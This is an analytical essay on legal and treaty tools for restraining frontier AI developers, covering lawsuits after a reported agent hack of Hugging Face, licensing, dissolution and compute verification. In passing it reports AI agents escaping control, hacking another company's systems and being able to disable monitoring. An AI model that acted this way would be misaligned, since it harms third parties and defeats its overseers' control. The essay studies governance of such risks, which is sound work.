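Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly causing unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points out that the company disabled the agents' guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. It also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents but does not prove that anyone at the company acted knowingly.

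LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm. The ban on unauthorised access would add little. If OpenAI did not knowingly access Hugging Face's computers, a second break-in of the same kind might not breach the order either, although OpenAI would find it harder to deny knowledge a second time.

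LASST must also show that it has standing, the right to bring the case. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it, but it argues that it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the attack. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

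The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the organisation did not spend the money on preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that LASST normally educates people about unsafe technology. The attorney general does not face this difficulty, because the state can sue without having lost anything. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the suit.

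On 12 November four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing more advanced models. An order against all five would partly answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. It might also be legally safer for the companies than an agreement to slow down together, because companies that separately obey a court have not made a deal with one another. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have already sued several of the companies for illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier".

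### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The agency does not appear to have accused any of them of breaking the law in this inquiry.

The FTC can act before harm occurs, against a business practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. It can also require a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

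The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated an earlier FTC order. An order against an AI developer could make the next violation much more expensive, if the order was clear enough for a court to enforce.

### Proving a harm that has not happened

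A claimant who wants an injunction before trial has to persuade the judge without a full hearing of the evidence. Under the federal test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. State courts consider similar factors.

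In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court removed the limits the Navy had challenged. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the Navy's need to train outweighed the danger to the whales. A developer whose models the military uses would surely cite this case.

Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot put right, and an AI catastrophe qualifies. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a catastrophe.

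Showing that the harm is likely is much harder. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a three-month halt to fix the fault would cost the developer $1.3 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the halt is well worth its cost. But a judge who asks whether the catastrophe is likely will refuse the order, because the chance is only 0.1%.

Judges have sometimes acted before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical landfill and dig up the waste. Experts had testified that the ground, which lay over an abandoned coal mine, would sink and let the chemicals escape. The court said the harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but argued that the more severe a potential harm is, the less probable it should have to be for a court to act. His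 approach would suit catastrophic AI better than the usual requirement of high probability.

Courts also rejected a lawsuit filed in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The two men who sued feared it might create a black hole and destroy the world. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that one of them, Walter Wagner, had no standing to sue, because his fear was speculative and the American government did not control the collider.

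Claimants against AI developers have better evidence. Agents have already escaped, and the people building the models have warned of disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But these warnings concern the technology in general, so a developer can reply that they do not show that a particular training run is dangerous.

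Claimants may therefore do better by asking for an order against a smaller, recurring harm. California can argue that another break-in is likely, because OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. An order to isolate dangerous tests properly would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, without the state having to prove that one is likely. California law also makes it easier for public authorities to get such orders. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that when a law provides for an injunction and the authority shows that it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

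The best evidence is in the developer's logs, test results and model weights, which may be trade secrets. A judge can limit access to lawyers and approved experts, but a claimant normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting that access. Even the state, which can issue subpoenas, says that OpenAI has withheld information.

An injunction must state clearly what the defendant has to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what counted as reasonable. An order to build only models "aligned with human values" would face the same objection, since there is no agreed test of alignment.

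Florida's demand for third-party approval would leave the technical decisions to an expert, but the judge would still have to choose the expert and the standard a model should meet. A more precise order might forbid any network connection during hacking tests and require the developer to keep complete logs. Such rules can quickly become outdated. OpenAI reported in October that some of its internally deployed agents could disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

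### Giving an agency the power to stop a model

A specialist agency can judge technical evidence more easily than a court can, and it does not need to show standing. The table compares an injunction with three ways of giving an agency a larger role.

| | Who decides | What starts the process | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge | A lawsuit | The claimant has to prove the danger |
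| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Its own evaluation or an expert alert | Many models used only internally |
| Anthropic-backed bill | A federal judge | An independent evaluator's report | The agency still has to win in court |
| Licence before training | A licensing agency | The developer's application | Secret training without a licence |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can also alert it to a danger.

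The Commission can order a withdrawal without a court's permission, so a developer that objects has to challenge the decision afterwards in the EU's courts. But a withdrawal would not affect a model that a company uses only in its American offices. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

Anthropic is promoting a federal bill under which a judge would make the final decision on whether to halt a model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Independent evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. If an evaluator found a risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge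 in Washington.

The evaluator's access to the company solves much of the trade secrets problem, and a duty to go to court makes it harder for officials to ignore a warning. But the developer is allowed to pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence, and a judge would still have to weigh disputed technical evidence. No other federal agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model, so the FTC would lose any power it has to do so. It is unclear whether the bill would also restrict state attorneys general. The reported power concerns releases, so it might not cover a model used only internally, like the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

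### Licences before training

Under a licensing system, nobody may train a sufficiently powerful model without permission. If experts disagree about whether a model is safe, a developer applying for a licence will probably be refused, whereas a claimant seeking an injunction on the same evidence would probably lose and the training would continue.

The American experience with thalidomide shows how much review before sale can matter. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. By the time doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961, it had harmed thousands of children, but very few in the United States. At the time, a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object by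 a deadline. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962.

Kelsey could ask for tests of an existing drug, but before training there is no model to test. A licensing agency would have to judge the developer's security, its forecasts of the model's abilities and its plans for stopping the training run. It could also grant permission in stages, requiring the developer to pause and test the model after a set amount of computing.

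Licensing can also block useful work. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although weak demand was partly responsible. Large developers can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so when Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, critics suspected him of trying to keep out competitors. A licence requirement also does not stop a company that secretly ignores it. Governments could make that harder by forbidding cloud companies to rent unlicensed customers enough chips for a frontier training run.

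### What dissolving a developer would do

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence includes forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". A government can dissolve a company by ending the registration that created it. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. Federal sentencing guidelines also call for a fine large enough to take everything a company owns if it operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. This provision would be hard to apply to a developer with tens of billions of dollars in lawful sales.

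Dissolving a company ends its legal existence but does not destroy its property. Whoever winds up the company sells its assets, pays its creditors and gives any remaining money to the shareholders. Unless the court orders otherwise, the weights of a dangerous model could therefore go to the highest bidder.

Arthur Andersen is the best-known example of a corporate death penalty, though no court ordered its dissolution. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited the energy company Enron, and its staff shredded documents as Enron collapsed. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and probation, but clients had started leaving as soon as prosecutors announced the charge, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. Andersen's worldwide staff fell from about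 85,000 to about 200 within a few years. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not properly told the jury that it had to find conscious wrongdoing.

Andersen was unusually vulnerable, because an auditor's business depends on its reputation and on official permission to work. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. A frontier developer is more like those companies, because many customers would keep using its model after a conviction if it was still the best available.

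Most of Andersen's staff and clients moved to its competitors. In 2002, former partners founded a tax firm that later took the Andersen name. AI researchers could move even faster. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Cloud companies own many of the chips a developer uses, and would rent them to somebody else.

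A court that wanted to end a dangerous project would therefore need to do more than dissolve the company. It could order the deletion of the weights, as the FTC did with Everalbum's models, and a new law could bar the responsible executives from running another developer. The researchers would still remember how they built the model, but they would have to train it again, which could take months and cost billions of dollars. The order would therefore delay the project even if it did not end it.

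Governments may also be unwilling to dissolve a developer they depend on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Suspending a licence is a more credible threat. It would stop the dangerous work without putting the weights up for sale, and a court could restore the licence if the evidence turned out to be wrong, whereas the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction too late to restore the firm.

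## Treaties that oblige states to prosecute private developers

A developer that loses its licence in one country may try to train the same model in another. Governments could prevent this with a treaty that requires every member to make the same conduct a crime, so that a developer could not move to another member country where it was legal. Each country would enforce the law through its own police, courts and prisons. Extradition between members would also be easier, because the conduct would be a crime in both countries.

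### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), bans states from making or using chemical weapons. Its *Article VII* requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. Each member must also extend that criminal law to its citizens wherever they are. A Belgian chemist who makes nerve gas in a country outside the convention therefore commits a crime under Belgian law. But the duty to cover conduct abroad applies only to individuals, so the convention does not require Belgium to prosecute a Belgian company for what it does there.

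Many members have not fully carried out these duties. By July 2025, 166 of 193 members had reported passing a law, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had covered all of the minimum requirements, which include penalties and controls on dangerous chemicals, and 132 reported that their laws fully covered citizens abroad. This is still a large improvement on the 1990s, when OPCW staff reviewed the first laws they received. Only 26 of those looked comprehensive enough to work, and only 18 covered citizens abroad.

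The figures rely on what governments report about themselves, and a law can exist without anyone enforcing it. Keeping the laws up to date has been harder than passing them. In November 2019 the members added new nerve agents to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later, OPCW staff could confirm that the change had taken effect in only 82 members. An AI treaty that limited computing power would probably need changes much more often. Some countries' chemical weapons laws refer to the convention's list, which can make changes apply automatically. An AI treaty could encourage members to do the same.

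### Security Council Resolution 1540

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but the UN Security Council can bind every UN member. As Chatham House explains, the Council declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, which allowed it to impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any "non-State actor" from making, acquiring, developing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances the work. If a resolution on AI used the same terms, they could cover investors and the cloud companies that rent out chips.

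In other ways the resolution requires less than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It mentions criminal or civil penalties only for breaches of export controls, and it does not require states to apply their laws to their citizens abroad. Its definition of a non-state actor also excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI resolution used the same definition, a government could protect a developer by hiring it.

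The Council asked for first reports within six months. Almost 22 years later, Security Council Report (2026) counted 185 states that had submitted one, which leaves eight that had not. A first report describes the steps a state has taken or intends to take, so a state may have submitted one without having passed a law. The United Nations recorded that 24 states had asked for help carrying out the resolution. In 2022 the Council voted unanimously to keep the monitoring committee until November 2032, according to the United Nations (2022).

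Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers. The five gave up little by supporting Resolution 1540, since none of them wanted terrorists to have nerve gas, but a limit on AI training would restrict their own companies.

### Extradite or prosecute

The 1984 Convention against Torture requires its members to make torture a crime. A member that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the torture happened abroad and everyone involved was foreign. The prosecutors can drop a weak case, but they must apply the same standards as for any other serious crime. The convention's definition of torture requires a public official's involvement, but treaties on hijacking and terrorist bombings apply similar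 clauses to private individuals.

The case of Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, shows how slowly such a clause can work. Habré fled to Senegal in 1990. Senegal had joined the convention in the 1980s, but in 2001 its highest court ruled that Senegalese courts could not try him for torture committed abroad, because the country had never passed the necessary law. Senegal passed one in 2007. Belgium, which wanted to try Habré itself, took Senegal to the International Court of Justice, which in 2012 ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

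The International Court of Justice also held that Senegal had no duty under the convention to prosecute acts committed before it joined. By the same reasoning, a country would not have to prosecute anyone for training runs that took place before it joined an AI treaty.

### What existing AI treaties require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign, although a signature alone does not bind them to carry it out. The treaty requires "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", effective remedies for human rights violations, and some form of oversight. It lists no crimes and sets no penalties, so a country can comply without prosecuting anybody.

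The convention also gives countries more leeway over companies than over public authorities. A country can apply the convention's principles to private developers or address the risks they create in some other suitable way. The convention exempts national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Members must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

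The Council of Europe has adopted treaties that require prosecutions in other fields. Its 2025 treaty on environmental crime obliges states to prosecute intentional conduct that causes disasters "tantamount to ecocide", according to Icarus Complex Magazine's *Ecocide Is the Missing Crime*. The Council's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires members to make hacking a crime and to ensure that companies can be held liable. But like the American hacking statute, the convention covers only intentional access, so it does not oblige countries to punish a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

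### What an AI offence would name

A treaty has to describe a crime clearly enough for well over a hundred legislatures to write it into their own law. If it just banned "superintelligence", courts in every member country would face the same problems of definition that the Sanders-Casar bill has. The table shows three narrower offences that would be easier to prove.

| Conduct | Mental state | Main difficulty |
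|---|---|---|
| Training a model above a computing limit without permission | Knowledge that the run would exceed the limit, or recklessness about it | The limit becomes outdated as training gets more efficient |
| Evading monitoring, for example by falsifying records of how chips were used | Intent to avoid detection | A monitoring system has to exist first |
| Concealing a dangerous capability from a regulator | Knowledge of the capability and intent to hide it | A developer can avoid knowing by not testing |

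For the first offence, the prosecutor would have to prove how large the training run was and what the founder knew about its size. It would not matter whether the founder believed the model was safe. But a founder charged with recklessly endangering the public could argue that they saw no danger. The concealment offence would need a separate duty to test and a rule about whose knowledge counts as the company's.

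Companies pose another problem, because some countries, including Germany, do not convict them of crimes. The OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials lets such countries impose non-criminal penalties, as long as these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". An AI treaty could do the same. It could also require members to punish their companies for conduct abroad, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require.

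### One developer in three countries

Suppose a company in country A secretly trains a model above the treaty's limit. When investigators start asking questions, its founder, a citizen of A, takes the model's weights to country B. Both countries belong to the treaty, which contains all the clauses described above. B must extradite the founder or submit the case to its own prosecutors, and any further training above the limit in B would be a new crime there.

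This works only if B has passed the necessary law. If countries implemented the AI treaty as they have the Chemical Weapons Convention, about a third of them would lack a complete law, and the founder could choose one of those. But the founder also needs chips and electricity. The two members that have not reported even a draft chemical weapons law, Eritrea and Papua New Guinea, are unlikely places for a frontier training run. For AI, whether the few countries with enough computing power pass the law matters more than how many countries do.

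The founder then moves to country C, which has not joined the treaty, and registers a new company there. C has no duty to arrest the founder or stop the training. A can still charge the founder for the first training run and, under the clause on citizens abroad, for later ones. A cannot make an arrest in C, but the founder would risk arrest when visiting any treaty member. Employees who are citizens of member countries would also be breaking their own countries' laws if they knowingly helped with the training, which might make it hard for the company to recruit them.

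If the founder gave up A's citizenship before starting another training run, the clause on citizens abroad might no longer apply. The extradite-or-prosecute clause could still cover the founder if, as in the Convention against Torture, it applied to anyone found in a member country, whatever their citizenship. C would object that its residents faced prison for work that was legal where they did it. That objection is stronger for AI training, which many governments subsidise, than for torture, which hardly any government openly defends.

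A Security Council resolution would bind C if it belonged to the UN, but somebody would still have to make C comply.

### Postericide

If C refused to act, an international court might try the founder, provided the conduct was an international crime. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes such a crime, "postericide". A person would commit it by "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

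McKinnon defines near extinction as a state in which some process could quickly kill most people, or everyone, if it continued. Creating or worsening such a process would be the crime, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a catastrophe. She compares this to drunk driving, where the prosecution must prove that the driver was over the alcohol limit but not that the particular journey was likely to kill someone.

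McKinnon bases her argument on human security, meaning people's access to what they need to live and their confidence that this access will last. People cannot enjoy their other rights without this security. Her argument does not depend on the value of future generations or human progress, which she thinks international criminal law is unlikely to protect. International criminal law already punishes widespread attacks on basic rights, and McKinnon argues that it should also punish conduct that endangers everyone's security at once. She adds that such trials express a community's condemnation, and that the community in this case would be all of humanity.

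AI is a difficult case for this argument. McKinnon's two detailed examples concern climate change, and she lists AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she accepts that exact probabilities can be ignored when the possible loss is massive and prevention is not too expensive. But Shue also requires that the mechanism of the loss is well understood and that the conditions for it are building up. Experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI meets these requirements. The comparison with drunk driving has a similar weakness, because legislatures can base alcohol limits on accident statistics, but no such statistics exist for extinction.

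A court would also need a more precise definition. Campaigners for a crime of ecocide (severe environmental destruction) face the same problem, according to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*. The definition in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* requires knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage. For acts that are otherwise lawful, the damage must also be clearly excessive compared with the expected benefits. Under a similar test, a developer who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could argue that this was not substantial, and that the diseases the model might cure justified the risk. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, which would not cover a reckless developer.

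McKinnon herself raises two practical objections to the new crime. It might weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile. It might also increase the danger by leading powerful people to hide what they are doing. The second objection is serious for AI, because regulators learn about most incidents from the developers.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) could not try anyone for postericide today. It can try only four crimes: genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression (Mackintosh, *How Long Until the Planet's Destruction Is an International Crime*). Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge, and McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The ICC also cannot try companies, so prosecutors would have to connect a developer's conduct to particular executives.

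The ICC's members could add postericide by amending the Rome Statute, but the amendment would not cover crimes committed by citizens of members that rejected it, or crimes committed on those members' territory. The United States and China have not joined the court. The court can normally try people for acts in a non-member country only if they are citizens of a member or the Security Council refers the case. The United States and China can each veto a referral.

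## Making states comply: verification, trade measures and hold-outs

A government that wants superintelligence for itself may shelter a private developer, as country C did for the founder, or run the project in its own laboratories. A treaty that only requires states to pass criminal laws helps little in either case, because the government would have to enforce those laws against a project it supports. The treaty therefore also needs a way to find out what governments are doing and a way to pressure those that cheat or stay out.

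### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

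The United States and China would lead MIRI's agreement through an Executive Council, at first with no other members. A technical body would do the daily work. The rules for training a model would depend on the number of computing operations:

- Up to 10^22 operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
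- Above 10^24, training would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. These limits are very strict. California's SB 53 treats a model as "frontier" only above a hundred times the draft's maximum, and DeepSeek used about three times the maximum to train V3 in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps them unchanged.

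To enforce the limits, governments would register the chips. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Companies would still own their chips and could run existing models on them, monitored by inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally not sell any to countries outside the agreement.

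The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations about two years from now would achieve what one of 10^25 achieves today (3^2.1 ≈ 10). The draft would prohibit or closely monitor research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Each country would need an agency to penalise researchers who broke these rules.

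A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could require the country to give up its chips, or call for sanctions.

But the council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. This part of the draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's version is therefore weakest where the two leading powers most need it, which is in inspecting each other. They would have to fall back on their own intelligence agencies, which MIRI expects them to use anyway.

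### What inspectors could find

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting the cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, the power lines and the waste heat. Inspectors could also visit other sites that use this much electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check for hidden AI chips.

The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice. With 16 chips, a run of 10^24 operations would take 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

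| H100 chips working together | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Power for the chips alone | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Difficult |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they could finish an illegal run within months and might escape notice. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, so sales records would reveal many of these clusters, but not smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit but allows two years for finding the smallest ones, so some countries would break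 the treaty in its first year without meaning to.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what they are being used for. Training a model has usually required much faster connections between chips than running one, so limiting a company to slow cables could let it serve customers but not train a new model. This difference is becoming less reliable because much training now consists of having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

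Mauricio Baker and colleagues were fairly hopeful about checking compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the devices. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that it will take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could trust remotely. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

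Checking how people use existing models is harder still. A company could ask one to design a better training method, and from outside this would look like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since, and compliance with the draft becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait.

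Research doesn't need a data centre, so inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This may be practical for the leading companies, which employ roughly 5,000 technical staff by MIRI's estimate. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

### Certifying countries instead of counting chips

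Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their laws and regulators met a common standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. To stay certified, a country might have to impose these bans.

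Suppose country C earns $12 billion a year by hosting developers that no other country would allow, and exports $20 billion a year of goods made with AI. If certified countries buy half of those exports, exclusion costs C $10 billion a year, so C stays out. If they buy 90%, exclusion costs $18 billion and C is better off joining. The pressure on each hold-out therefore grows as others join, but it is weak at the start unless some large markets join first.

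The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and now includes every country, worked partly through trade limits. Members stopped importing those chemicals from non-members and later stopped exporting to them. South Korea joined in 1992, apparently in large part because of these limits. Rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes, and China and India joined after the agreement to create it.

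Limits on selling chips could work quite well for AI, because so few companies make the chips. The ban on goods made with AI would be much harder to apply. The Montreal Protocol's members considered restricting goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer would have just as much trouble telling whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a car. Industry also had substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a government that wants superintelligence may see no substitute for it.

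Cheating on the protocol was also easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because banned gases can be measured in the atmosphere and a training run leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned gas in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then dropped.

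Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. It sends assessors to examine each country's laws and how well they work, and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. Banks then become more cautious about dealing with those countries. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

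Chip makers and cloud companies could put pressure on countries on an AI list, as banks do with countries on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. But the task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, while many still did little to stop money laundering in practice. Powerful countries also have less to fear from being listed. The United States has never been on either list, although assessors found in 2016 that it largely failed to record who really owned its companies. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the black list for years without meeting the task force's demands.

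Certifiers would need a common standard, and national rules have little in common so far. Of the 17 jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model to decide which models their rules cover. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs. That might be enough to start a certification system, but the main rivals would be in different clubs.

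One possible standard is a short list of "red lines", things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for. Chinese and Western scientists produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under the statement, countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met the standard, which is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed.

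In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI and have the agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of red lines to governments. The campaign's plan for a treaty combined clear prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee both.

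Red lines would restrict far fewer useful AI systems than MIRI's limits would, but they are harder to check. An inspector can count chips without understanding the model, but has to test the model to learn whether it crosses a red line. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction. The same answer might help one person build a weapon and be useless to another, depending on what each intends and already knows.

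### When a state walks out

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1993 inspectors asked to see two sites that might have held evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not make North Korea disarm.

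The inspections exposed the problem a decade before North Korea left, but the treaty let a country acquire nuclear technology as a member and keep it after leaving. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring 12 months' notice before withdrawal. During that time, the departing country must give up or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, but a country that has decided to break out may refuse.

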